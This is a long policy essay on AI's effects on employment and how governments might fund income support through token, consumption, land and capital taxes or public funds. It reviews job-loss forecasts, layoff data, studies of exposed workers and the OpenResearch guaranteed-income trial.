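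In a 2024 essay, Khosla estimated that AI could do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs, which is 64 percent of all work if every job counts equally. This is a forecast of what machines will be able to do, and it could come true with very different effects on employment. If five people each have a fifth of their old tasks left, their employer might keep one of them, or keep all five and take on five times as many customers.

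The first part of Altman's 2021 forecast has come true, since people were using chatbots to read contracts and answer medical questions well before March 2026. He had not said how many lawyers or doctors would lose work as a result. He was vaguer in September 2025, when he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he could imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the economy's tasks in the "not very distant future". By mid-2026 both he and Amodei had softened their warnings about job losses.

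"My prediction is that work will be optional," Musk told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, giving a range of 10 to 20 years. He has since named 2036, near the early end of that range, as the year when money will no longer matter. His forecast is also the most sweeping, because work becomes optional only if machines can produce enough and people without jobs receive a share of it.

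Under the McKinsey and German estimates, people would have to change jobs, but most would still have work. Ramírez and colleagues think the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Their figure of 11 million ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt the technology. Nahles's figure of 800,000 jobs is under 2 percent of German employment, or about 53,000 jobs a year over 15 years. The same share of American jobs would be about 2.8 million over 15 years, while Amodei's lower figure implies 10 million more unemployed people in five years.

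Even under the mild forecasts, the 52-year-old office worker could be unemployed for years, even if the economy gained jobs over the decade. Nahles's agency expects significant disruption in German sectors including business services, banking and insurance. Ramírez and colleagues expect office and administrative support to shrink while healthcare, construction and management grow. Only about one in seven of the displaced workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of those jobs require a credential.

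### The official figures

The unemployment rate fell in November from 4.1 percent in October, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month, as some people stopped looking for work. The labour force shrank by a million over the past year. Counting all million as unemployed would put the rate at about 4.6 percent, still lower than in most years since 1948. Many of those who left had probably retired, and lower immigration also shrinks the labour force.

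Carl Weinberg of the consultancy High Frequency Economics argued in a research note, quoted by Rainey, that the economy is at or near full employment and cannot add many jobs because few idle people are left to fill them. Wage growth is a reason to doubt this. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to raise pay faster than that. Weak hiring would also explain why employment has stopped growing, though neither explanation shows that AI is responsible.

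Few workers are losing their jobs. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). The labour force in 1969 was less than half its present size, so the risk of a layoff is now much lower. But graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim, so their difficulties would not appear in these numbers.

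### What employers say about their layoffs

Each month Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief on the firm's latest report, reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026. That was 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

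AI's share of announced job cuts has grown partly because other cuts have shrunk. In 2025 its share was 4.5 percent, according to Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026), while cuts linked to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, made up 24.4 percent. Without the DOGE cuts, AI's share for 2025 would have been about 6 percent. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts total announced cuts this year at 692,510, down 41 percent, mostly because the government and retailers have cut far fewer jobs.

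| Month in 2026 | Announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | About 7,600 | 7 percent |
| April | 83,387 | About 21,700 | 26 percent |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40 percent |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3 percent |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28 percent |

HR Dive reported that May's figure was the highest since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts. The swings must come mostly from a few large companies' decisions about when to announce cuts and how to explain them, since AI's capabilities did not fall between May and October and then recover in November. Procter & Gamble, the maker of Tide and Pampers, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Ohio, where it has its headquarters, led all states that month with 15,790 announced cuts. If Challenger attributed that plan to AI,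 one company's programme for the next four years may account for most of November's AI-attributed total. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises treating the count with caution, partly because it does not separate imminent layoffs from distant ones.

Employers also have reasons to give a misleading explanation. Blaming layoffs on AI can make a company look efficient to investors, when blaming falling sales would make it look weak. Other companies may prefer not to mention AI because customers and unions would object. In March 2025, New York State added a question about automation to the notice that employers must file before a mass layoff, and for most of the first year no company cited automation as a cause. The incentives to exaggerate and to conceal AI's role may not cancel out, and the Challenger figures cannot show which is stronger.

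Even an employer that honestly cites AI as the reason for job cuts may not mean that AI has replaced the workers. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for those roles is going to AI, whether or not it is replacing individual jobs. A company might dismiss 500 marketing staff to pay for data centres, although no machine does the marketing. The staff lose their wages either way, but a programme that requires workers to prove that AI displaced them, as Senator Wyden's plan for wage security presumably would, might turn them away.

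The totals are also small beside ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the cuts that companies attributed to AI this year equal less than 1 percent of all layoffs and dismissals. Counts of the announced cuts also differ. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, while Challenger had counted about 193,000 by then.

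The one new development in November's report is the range of companies cutting jobs. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger: "These are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies." Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. One month is thin evidence of a trend, but the 52-year-old would be likely to work for this kind of employer.

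### The people who are never hired

An employer can cut staff without laying anyone off by not replacing people who leave. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers, and 12 percent of them retire or leave each year. If AI takes over enough of the work that the insurer stops replacing them, it will have about 774 handlers after two years. Challenger would have no announcement to count, and no dismissed handlers would file for unemployment. The people who would have been hired may not know those jobs would have existed. Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's layoff tally misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink through attrition.

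In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published "Fewer Rungs, New Bridges". The report estimates that if white-collar employment had kept to its 2005–2019 growth path, there would be about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than there are. "They're not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote of the missing workers (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

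The gap depends heavily on the projected growth rate for white-collar employment. If that rate were half a percentage point a year lower after 2019, the gap would now be about 400,000. Slower growth is plausible in a country whose labour force has begun to shrink. The report's simpler comparison is harder to explain away and points to a problem specific to office work. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

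AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom, and the timing supports these explanations. Office employment began to fall in late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), when ChatGPT had barely launched. The Census Bureau found in autumn 2023 that fewer than 4 percent of businesses used AI. The share is now 25 percent, though the bureau has since broadened the question. AI could be prolonging a slump that it did not start. If Goldman's drag of 11,000 jobs a month had applied from May 2023 to October 2026, it would account for about 460,000 jobs, less than a third of the 1.5 million.

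Job advertisements are more direct evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, but the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The drop in those industries is far smaller than a loss of half of entry-level jobs, but it is where Amodei said to look.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, argues that governments should respond to the threat to hiring by putting full employment ahead of cash payments. He would use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. A tight labour market lets workers choose between offers and bargain for better pay. The new jobs could help graduates who don't qualify for benefits tied to layoffs. But it will be hard to persuade a legislature that the country needs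 these jobs while unemployment is 4 percent.

### What the studies of exposed workers find

To isolate the effect of AI, economists compare workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen made this comparison in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), using monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

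The 13 percent figure accounts for changes that affected each firm as a whole. If a company kept 100 young staff in the jobs least exposed to AI, a group of 100 in the most exposed jobs would typically have shrunk to 87. A general hiring freeze at the company therefore can't explain the gap. The result also held when the economists left out technology firms, whose pandemic hiring boom was the obvious alternative explanation, and the losses occurred mainly where AI automates tasks instead of helping people with them. But their method can't rule out other changes that affect only junior office jobs. The decline also began surprisingly early, in late 2022, when few firms were using AI.

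"Labor market impacts of AI" (2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compares unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among those whose jobs had no exposure. Its measure of exposure combines the tasks that language models could do in theory with those for which people were using Claude at work. The government's monthly household survey showed no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed group since late 2022. Massenkoff and McCrory calculated that they would have detected a doubling of that group's rate from 3 to 6 percent, similar to the rough doubling of the national rate in the Great Recession.

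They did find a warning sign among workers aged 22 to 25, who started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022. The fall was only just statistically significant, and older workers saw no such fall. A 23-year-old who fails to get a programming job may stay in an old job, take one in a shop or go back to university, and so would not count as unemployed. That would reconcile their two findings, and it fits the Stanford result. Anthropic cites both studies in its framework.

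Edlich and Slok (2026), however, found no detectable effect on employment. Their study for the asset manager Apollo, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and also uses data on what people do with Claude. It compares changes in heavily exposed occupations after 2023 with changes in the others. Employment did not diverge detectably, but real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent relative to the rest. They estimate the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

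Edlich and Slok's results conflict with the Stanford study, in which pay barely moved and the number of young workers fell. Part of the difference may be that Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations. People under 26 are a small part of most occupations, so a 13 percent fall in their numbers would hardly change the total. The wage losses Edlich and Slok found were largest among the lowest earners, reaching 24.3 percent for service workers, but people use Claude most for programming and other office work. This suggests that something besides AI may have affected low-paid workers after 2023. If the wage finding is right, however, unemployment benefits would not reach most of the people AI is harming, since they still have jobs.

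The most precise finding of no effect comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They reported in 2025 that chatbots had changed neither, and that their data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Workers said the tools saved them about 3 percent of their time. The records ended in 2024, before companies could give AI systems whole projects to carry out.

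The American studies have the same limitation to a lesser degree. The first version of the Stanford paper used payroll records up to July 2025, and Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025. Massenkoff and McCrory published in March 2026, two months before the peak in layoffs that employers blamed on AI. None covers the autumn of 2026, when insurers and consumer goods companies began to blame layoffs on AI too.

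## Where would the money come from, and is it enough?

A modest new tax could fund $1,000 a month for each American who loses a job to AI, at the levels of job loss economists have modelled. Paying every adult that much would cost more than the federal income tax now raises. A 5 percent public stake in OpenAI would not cover the cost of either. A tax on everything people buy would raise far more than a tax on AI, the option company leaders and politicians talk about most.

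### The bill for $1,000 a month

The United States has about 267 million adults. Giving each of them $12,000 a year, roughly three-quarters of the poverty line for one person, would cost $3.2 trillion. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the federal government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The payment would take 59 percent of that revenue. It would also cost more than the entire individual income tax raised in fiscal 2025, which was $2.66 trillion, according to the U.S. Treasury.

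The cost is much lower if only people without work get the money. The first two rows below use Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, and the third uses the 25 percent unemployment rate of 1933.

| Who gets $12,000 a year | People | Yearly cost | Share of 2026 federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People out of work because of AI, milder scenario | 3 million | $36 billion | Under 1 percent |
| People out of work because of AI, harsher scenario | 14 million | $170 billion | 3 percent |
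| All the unemployed, at the 1933 rate | 42 million | $510 billion | 9 percent |
| Every adult | 267 million | $3.2 trillion | 59 percent |

If the 14 million people in the second row had earned $60,000 each, the government would also lose about $130 billion a year in payroll taxes, bringing the total cost to about $300 billion. That is still less than a tenth of the cost of paying everyone.

The government could borrow the money. Borrowing for the universal payment would have raised the 2026 deficit from $2 trillion to $5.2 trillion, or about 17 percent of GDP. By comparison, *12-Month Deficit Totals $1.7 Trillion, Debt Approaches 100% of GDP*, from CRFB, a Washington group that campaigns for smaller deficits, puts the 2025 deficit at $1.78 trillion, or 5.9 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $30 trillion. Interest on the existing debt of just over $40 trillion cost $1.36 trillion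 last year. Borrowing for ten years of payments would add $32 trillion of debt and, at the same average interest rate, about $1.1 trillion a year in interest. Borrowing makes sense for a temporary shock that affects a few million people, though Anthropic warns that large deficits may leave the country little room even for that.

### Gross cost and net cost

Supporters of basic income reply that $3.2 trillion is the gross cost, and that savings and taxes would recover much of it. Savings on existing programmes would help less than many people expect. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) puts spending on income security at $608 billion in the first ten months of the fiscal year, a rate of about $730 billion a year. That category includes food aid, disability benefits and unemployment insurance, but also the pensions of retired federal employees. Ending all of this spending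 would cover less than a quarter of the gross cost and leave many poor families worse off.

Social Security is larger, but the average retired worker already receives about $2,000 a month from it. If the government counted those benefits towards the new payment, most pensioners would get nothing extra, and the cost would fall by roughly $700 billion.

Taxes would recover more, because most people would pay for part of their own cheque. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts personal income at about 80 percent of GDP, or $24 trillion. An extra flat tax of 13.3 percent on that income would raise $3.2 trillion. Someone with an income of $60,000 would pay $8,000 more tax, receive $12,000 and end up $4,000 ahead. At $90,000 the tax would equal the payment, and at $200,000 the person would lose about $14,700.

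The net cost is the money that moves from people with incomes above $90,000 to people with incomes below it. Making all incomes equal would require moving roughly 35 to 40 percent of American income, and the same share of the $3.2 trillion gross cost gives a net cost of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The net cost is a fairer measure of how much the better-off would lose. The gross cost matters too, because everyone would pay 13.3 cents more tax on each extra dollar they earned, and some would respond by working less or hiding income. The calculation also assumes that the tax reaches income that now mostly goes untaxed, such as employer health insurance.

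### How large would a public fund have to be?

Stan's figure of $850 billion for OpenAI dates from June 2026, and the company's value will have changed since. Each additional $100 billion in value would add only about 60 cents per person to the yearly payout from a 5 percent stake. The table is based on 340 million residents and a fund that keeps its capital and pays out 4 percent a year.

| Public holding | Value | One-time share per resident | Yearly payout per resident |
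|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 50 percent of OpenAI | $425 billion | $1,250 | $50 |
| Sanders's fund, at his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |
| A fund that pays every adult $12,000 | $80 trillion | $235,000 | $9,400 ($12,000 per adult) |

The $80 trillion fund would be more than two and a half times US GDP and about 40 times the size of Norway's fund, the largest in the world. It would exceed the combined value of all companies on American stock exchanges at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's value grew a hundredfold, to $85 trillion, a 5 percent stake would pay each resident $500 a year.

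Sanders's fund would come closest, but it could pay out only the dividends it received. If dividends were 1 or 2 percent of the shares' value, each resident would get between $200 and $400 a year instead of $820. If the money went only to displaced workers, the same $70 billion to $140 billion a year would pay $12,000 each to between 6 million and 12 million of them.

A government could also save up the $80 trillion in about 45 years if it invested $500 billion a year, slightly more than the corporate income tax raised in 2025, and earned 5 percent a year above inflation. Korinek and Lockwood instead defend public funds as insurance that would pay most when revenue from wage taxes collapses.

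### Who bears each tax

| Tax on | Who bears it | Revenue if AI raises output | Which government can collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Workers | Falls behind the economy if pay does | Where the worker lives |
| Capital gains | People who sell shares or property | Rises, but only when owners sell | Where the owner lives |
| Company profits | Mostly shareholders, partly workers | Rises with profits, after deductions for new equipment | Where the company books its profits |
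| Automated labour | Firms that automate, then their customers | Rises, if officials can define it | Where the firm operates |
| AI revenue or tokens | AI companies and their customers | Rises with use, falls with prices | Where the customer is |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends | Rises with spending | Where the customer is |
| Land | Landowners | Rises if land gets dearer | Where the land is |

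**Capital gains.** Americans have reported about $1 trillion to $2 trillion in capital gains a year recently. An extra 10 percentage points of tax on $1.5 trillion would raise $150 billion if nobody put off selling. That would nearly cover payments to 14 million displaced workers but less than 5 percent of a universal payment. Many owners would put off selling, which is the main weakness of Khosla's plan. Gains also fall sharply in a stock market crash, when unemployment is usually rising.

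**Company profits.** Even a 100 percent tax on profits would not pay for a universal payment. The corporate income tax raised $452 billion in fiscal 2025 at a rate of 21 percent, which implies taxable profits of about $2.2 trillion. Revenue from the tax also may not grow with AI. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that it fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, while revenue from income and payroll taxes rose. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so a firm that fills a data centre with AI servers can cut its tax bill for that year. Some of the lost revenue should return later, because the firm will have no deductions left for that equipment.

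**Automated labour.** The usual argument for taxing automated labour is neutrality. If the state taxes a worker's wage but not the software that does the same job, it gives firms a tax incentive to automate. Suppose AI services costing $10,000 a year replace the 52-year-old on $60,000. The government loses about $9,000 in payroll taxes. Taxing the software at the same rate as the wage, about 15 percent, would raise $1,500. Recovering the whole loss would take a 90 percent rate, which would stop firms from buying much useful software. Equal rates would remove the tax incentive, but software that cheap would replace the worker anyway.

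### How a token tax would work

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a machine-learning conference paper, gives the most detailed account of a tax on AI use. The AI company would add a percentage, such as 10 percent, to what it charges for tokens and pass the money to the government of the customer's country. Small AI companies would be exempt.

An AI company might report fewer tokens than it sold, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the count. If it could not do so, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model. Norway has similarly taxed oil at official prices so that producers could not understate their earnings. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model.

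Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as highly auditable, but they concede that nobody has yet worked out outside checks or standard amounts. For now, every audit would need the inside access that companies guard most closely. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. A firm that runs a free model on its own computers would escape the tax unless governments kept track of advanced chips.

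Most business spending on AI that replaces workers would also escape a token tax, by design. Irwin and colleagues and Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final consumers, so an insurer that bought AI to do the 52-year-old's job would not pay it. Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxing the tools firms use makes everything they produce more expensive and reduces output. They would rather let firms choose the cheapest way to produce and then tax what households buy, a principle that goes back to work by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees in 1971. The exemption also suits AI companies that sell mostly to businesses, and Korinek now has a tie to one. His lecture slides for the Bank of England, *Transformative AI* (2026), list the Anthropic Institute among his affiliations. The principle was standard among economists long before that, so the tie is a reason to look at who would gain from the exemption,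 but not much of a reason to reject the argument.

German consumers already pay 19 percent value-added tax (VAT) on chatbot subscriptions. In countries with a VAT, a token tax limited to consumers would mostly be an increase in an existing tax. Greg Casar's bill in the United States would also tax sales to businesses.

Even that broader tax could pay only for targeted support. If companies sold $1 trillion of AI services a year, a 10 percent tax on all those sales would raise $100 billion, enough to pay $12,000 to about 8 million people. The 3 percent rate that Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 would raise $30 billion, slightly less than the milder scenario would cost. Giving every adult $12,000 would take a 10 percent tax on $32 trillion of AI sales, which is more than GDP.

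Falling token prices could also reduce revenue. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computing operations because engineers keep finding ways to produce the same text with less computing. They argue that revenue from a token tax would hold steady. But their tax is a percentage of the price, and cheaper computing usually leads to cheaper tokens. If the price of a token fell by 90 percent and people used five times as many, the tax would raise half as much as before. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would become a heavier burden relative to the price each time the price fell.

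### Would a tax slow AI down or drive it abroad?

A token tax would slow AI adoption somewhat. Korinek and Lockwood use the rule that the economic loss from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 10 percent token tax would raise about three times as much as a 3 percent one but do about eleven times the damage. Several small taxes therefore do less economic damage than one large tax that raises the same amount, which is a reason not to rely on AI taxes alone.

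Irwin and colleagues also take up an objection based on the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. The objection is that as AI gets cheaper, more people use it and benefit from it, so a tax that raises its price would hold back those gains. They propose collecting the tax only when AI produces exceptional growth or profits. They also want governments to pass the law early, before states that depend on machine taxes lose interest in their citizens. A law passed early can include a trigger for when collection begins, but the first people to lose work would get nothing from the tax.

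The risk of relocation seems smaller than they suggest. They cite evidence that inventors and innovative firms move to places with lower taxes, but that evidence concerns taxes on income and profits. When a tax depends on where the customer is, an AI company can't avoid it by moving its head office from San Francisco to Dubai. A multinational customer could still avoid a tax on business sales by buying its AI through a foreign subsidiary.

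### The case for taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood start from the tax that AI threatens most. If workers receive a share *s* of national income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls, the most that a wage tax can ever raise, as a share of output, is

*s* / (1 + ε*s*).

Workers' share is now about two-thirds of output. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling on tax revenue is 50 percent of output, twice the 25 percent or so that all American governments collect in taxes. If workers' share fell to a fifth, the ceiling would be 18 percent, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 91 percent. The government might still have more money than it does today, because 18 percent of an economy three times the size would be more than half of today's GDP. But people tend to compare their incomes with those around them, so the pressure to redistribute would grow too.

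A tax on consumption falls on people who live on wealth as well as people who live on wages. A constant rate of 16 percent on everything people buy has the same effect as taking 13.8 percent of all future wages and all existing wealth. A retired couple with $1 million in savings would pay about $138,000 in tax as they spent it all. Unlike a tax on profits or capital gains, a constant consumption tax doesn't reduce the return on saving, so people have as much reason to invest as before.

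Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, or $20 trillion, so a 16 percent tax on all of it would raise the $3.2 trillion. Anyone who spends less than about $87,000 a year, tax included, would get back more than they paid. Without the payment, the tax would be harsh on the poor, who spend nearly everything they have. Existing VATs usually exempt most rents and health care, and they raise little more than half of what a tax on all spending would, so the rate would have to be nearly 30 percent, higher than any country's standard VAT.

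If wages almost disappeared, the same tax might also have to replace everything governments collect now. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that this would require a rate of 37.5 percent, before funding any new payments. Adding a basic income of $12,000 would raise the rate above 50 percent in an economy of today's size.

Korinek and Lockwood prove that everyone gains when a consumption tax replaces a tax on investment income, but their proof assumes that people can always borrow and that nobody's earning power changes relative to anyone else's. Neither assumption holds for a 52-year-old whose occupation has just disappeared. Korinek and Lockwood accept that some tax on investment returns makes sense when the consumption tax cannot be raised high enough.

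They also expect a consumption tax to fail if the owners of AI, or AI systems themselves, reinvest nearly everything and buy little for human use. The state would then have to tax the capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. A 4 percent tax on $80 trillion of AI capital would raise $3.2 trillion, the same as the payout from the $80 trillion fund, without the state needing to own any of the capital.

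### Would the cheques cause inflation?

Elon Musk has avoided most of these questions by arguing that cheques would not push prices up. Mullick (2026) reported the argument in June in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*. According to Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, the cheques would offset a fall in prices, a solution that economists reject.

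A rough way to estimate the effect on prices is to divide the money people spend by the goods available. American output is about $30 trillion a year, and so is spending on it. If the government created $3.2 trillion of new money and people spent all of it, they would spend $33.2 trillion on $30 trillion of goods, and prices would rise by about 11 percent. To prevent that, output would have to grow by an extra 11 percent that year, and it normally grows by 2 or 3 percent. Musk promises a high income. If that meant $60,000 per adult, the new money would come to $16 trillion, and output would have to rise by more than half to keep prices steady.

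Even if robots eventually raised output by 11 percent, as Musk could argue they will, the cheques would keep prices level only if nobody else spent more. Alex Imas and Phil Trammell told Patel that a collapse in demand is unlikely. If they are right, the robots' owners would spend more, leaving no gap in spending for the cheques to fill. The government would then have to tax the owners first, which would move purchasing power instead of creating it. Payments fully covered by taxes add little to total spending, so they need not raise the general level of prices much, even without fast growth.

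A growing economy needs more money, and a government could give the new money away. The Federal Reserve has issued roughly $5 trillion, counting cash and the deposits that banks keep with it. If output grew by 10 percent in a year, faster than in any year since the Second World War, the Fed could create about $500 billion without raising prices. That is about $1,900 per adult, less than a sixth of $12,000.

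The closest test came during the pandemic, when the US government sent households about $800 billion in three rounds of cheques, mostly with borrowed money. Prices rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022. The cheques explain only part of that rise, because broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine also pushed prices up. But paying $1,000 a month for a single year would cost four times as much as the cheques did.

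### Land and other things robots can't make

Average prices can hold steady while the things people most need become more expensive. Suppose robots double factory output, cheques double everyone's money income, and people keep spending a third of their income on rent. Phones stay at the old price, because twice as much money is buying twice as many of them. But the number of city-centre flats hasn't changed, so a rent of $900 a month rises to $1,800. If money incomes stay the same instead, the price of phones halves and the rent stays at $900. In both cases, rent doubles relative to the price of phones.

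Robots could ease this by building upwards, where planning rules allow it, but they could not make more seafront or more of a particular surgeon's or singer's time. Kanchwala reports in *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'* that Musk expects falling prices to define the next era. That may come true for manufactured goods while people still need money for housing. If rents kept rising, a fixed cheque of $1,000 would cover less of the rent each year.

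Some of the money would end up with landlords, which strengthens the case for taxing land. Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Altman's 2021 projection of $13,500 per adult used a value of $30 trillion for private land. At that value, a 1 percent annual tax would raise about $300 billion before land prices adjusted. That would cover the full cost of the harsher scenario, including lost payroll taxes. Valuers would have to value land separately from the buildings on it, and homeowners with little cash would object, as they do to existing property taxes.

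### Which revenue grows by itself, and for whom?

If AI makes the country much richer, existing taxes will bring in more without any new law. In the most disruptive scenario of Dynan and colleagues, all the extra income goes to owners of capital, who pay about 15 percent tax on it. Output would then have to rise by $21 trillion, or about 70 percent, to bring in another $3.2 trillion in tax. That would take less than six years at 10 percent annual growth, about 14 at 4 percent and about 27 at 2 percent. Pensions, health care and interest would almost certainly absorb part of the extra revenue, so it would take longer. If Musk's forecast of abundance came true, taxes would eventually cover his cheques, but only some years after the machines had transformed the economy.

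Governments have often introduced new taxes after large economic changes. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives the modern income tax and the VAT as examples, and adds that the response sometimes came late. The United States is the only large rich country without a VAT, so it would have to introduce the tax that Korinek and Lockwood recommend, while European countries could raise their existing rates.

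Taxes on profits and capital gains would mostly go to the United States, where the largest AI companies and many of their shareholders are. A token tax would be collected in the customer's country, which Irwin and colleagues regard as one of its two main advantages, because places with no AI company could still raise money. They expect the United States to resist and suggest that a group of countries, such as the European Union, act together. A token tax would still not help a country like the Philippines, whose lost work was done for customers abroad, because those customers' countries would collect the tax.

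The German cabinet has quarrelled over an AI tax, but the potential revenue is encouraging. If German customers bought €50 billion of AI services a year, a 10 percent tax would raise €5 billion. That would pay the basic benefit of €563 a month, excluding help with rent, to about 740,000 people, close to the 800,000 lost jobs in Andrea Nahles's estimate.

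## What happened when people were given cash without conditions?

If people stop working when the government sends them money, the government loses tax revenue on top of the cost of the payments. In the trials so far, most people went on working. In the largest recent American trial, the payments reduced the share of recipients with a job by about four percentage points. Smaller trials in Germany and in Stockton, California, found no reduction, but they had too few participants to rule out one of that size. All these trials took place while jobs were available, so they are weak evidence about a country where AI has made work scarce.

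### The OpenResearch trial

Sam Altman's basic income project became a non-profit called OpenResearch, and he gave about $14 million of his own money to its study. Economists from four universities analysed the results with OpenResearch's staff, using methods they had registered in advance. Pathways to Work, a federal clearinghouse that grades research on employment programmes, gives the study's design a high rating.

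Two charities made the payments around Dallas and Chicago from November 2020 to October 2023. Of the 3,000 participants, 1,000 were randomly chosen to receive $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. All were aged 21 to 40, with household incomes of no more than three times the poverty line. Average household income was about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by 40 percent.

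*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups using surveys, time diaries kept on a phone and the wage reports employers send to the states. The table uses the paper's January 2026 revision.

| Outcome | $50 group | Effect of getting $1,000 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63 percent | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | 1.3 fewer |
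| Own yearly income, without the payments | $33,500 | About $1,800 less |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | $48,200 | About $3,200 less |
| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | 0.8 months longer |
| Measured spending per month | $4,169 | $284 more |

The $1,000 payments lowered employment, relative to the $50 group, by 2.3 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 points in the employers' reports. The economists prefer the combined figure of 4.1. Employment still rose in both groups as the pandemic ended. In the surveys, it went from 58 percent before the payments to an average of 74 percent in the $50 group and about 72 percent in the $1,000 group. The reduction in work came mostly from recipients leaving a job or going without one for longer, rather than working shorter weeks, perhaps because low-wage jobs offer little choice of hours. Recipients' partners cut their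 hours by about as much as recipients did. Even so, the average recipient's household was about $8,200 a year better off than one in the $50 group.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They showed more interest in starting a business but did not start significantly more businesses. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare or study, and did not find better jobs. Their hourly wages were 13 cents lower on average, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Other economists the team asked to predict the results were fairly accurate about hours and employment, but many wrongly expected wages and college enrolment to rise.

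Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but the gain had shrunk by the second and disappeared by the third. Improvements in stress, mental health and access to food faded in a similar way. A companion paper on health, quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, reported "a precise null effect" on a range of physical health measures, including blood tests. Recipients were more likely to report a disability, possibly because they saw doctors more often and received more diagnoses.

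In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) estimated that the payments raised household spending by at least $300 a month. Surveys usually miss some spending, so the true figure is probably higher. Over three years, each recipient got $34,200 more than someone in the comparison group, yet their net worth hardly changed. The money gave recipients a better standard of living and some time off, but left them with little to fall back on when the payments ended.

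Later papers looked at the rest of the household. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. Parents also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, perhaps because they were watching more closely, and the children did not do much better at school. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that other household members together earned about $1,700 a year less. Partners were less likely to win a promotion or move to a better job, though other household members were more likely to be in education or training.

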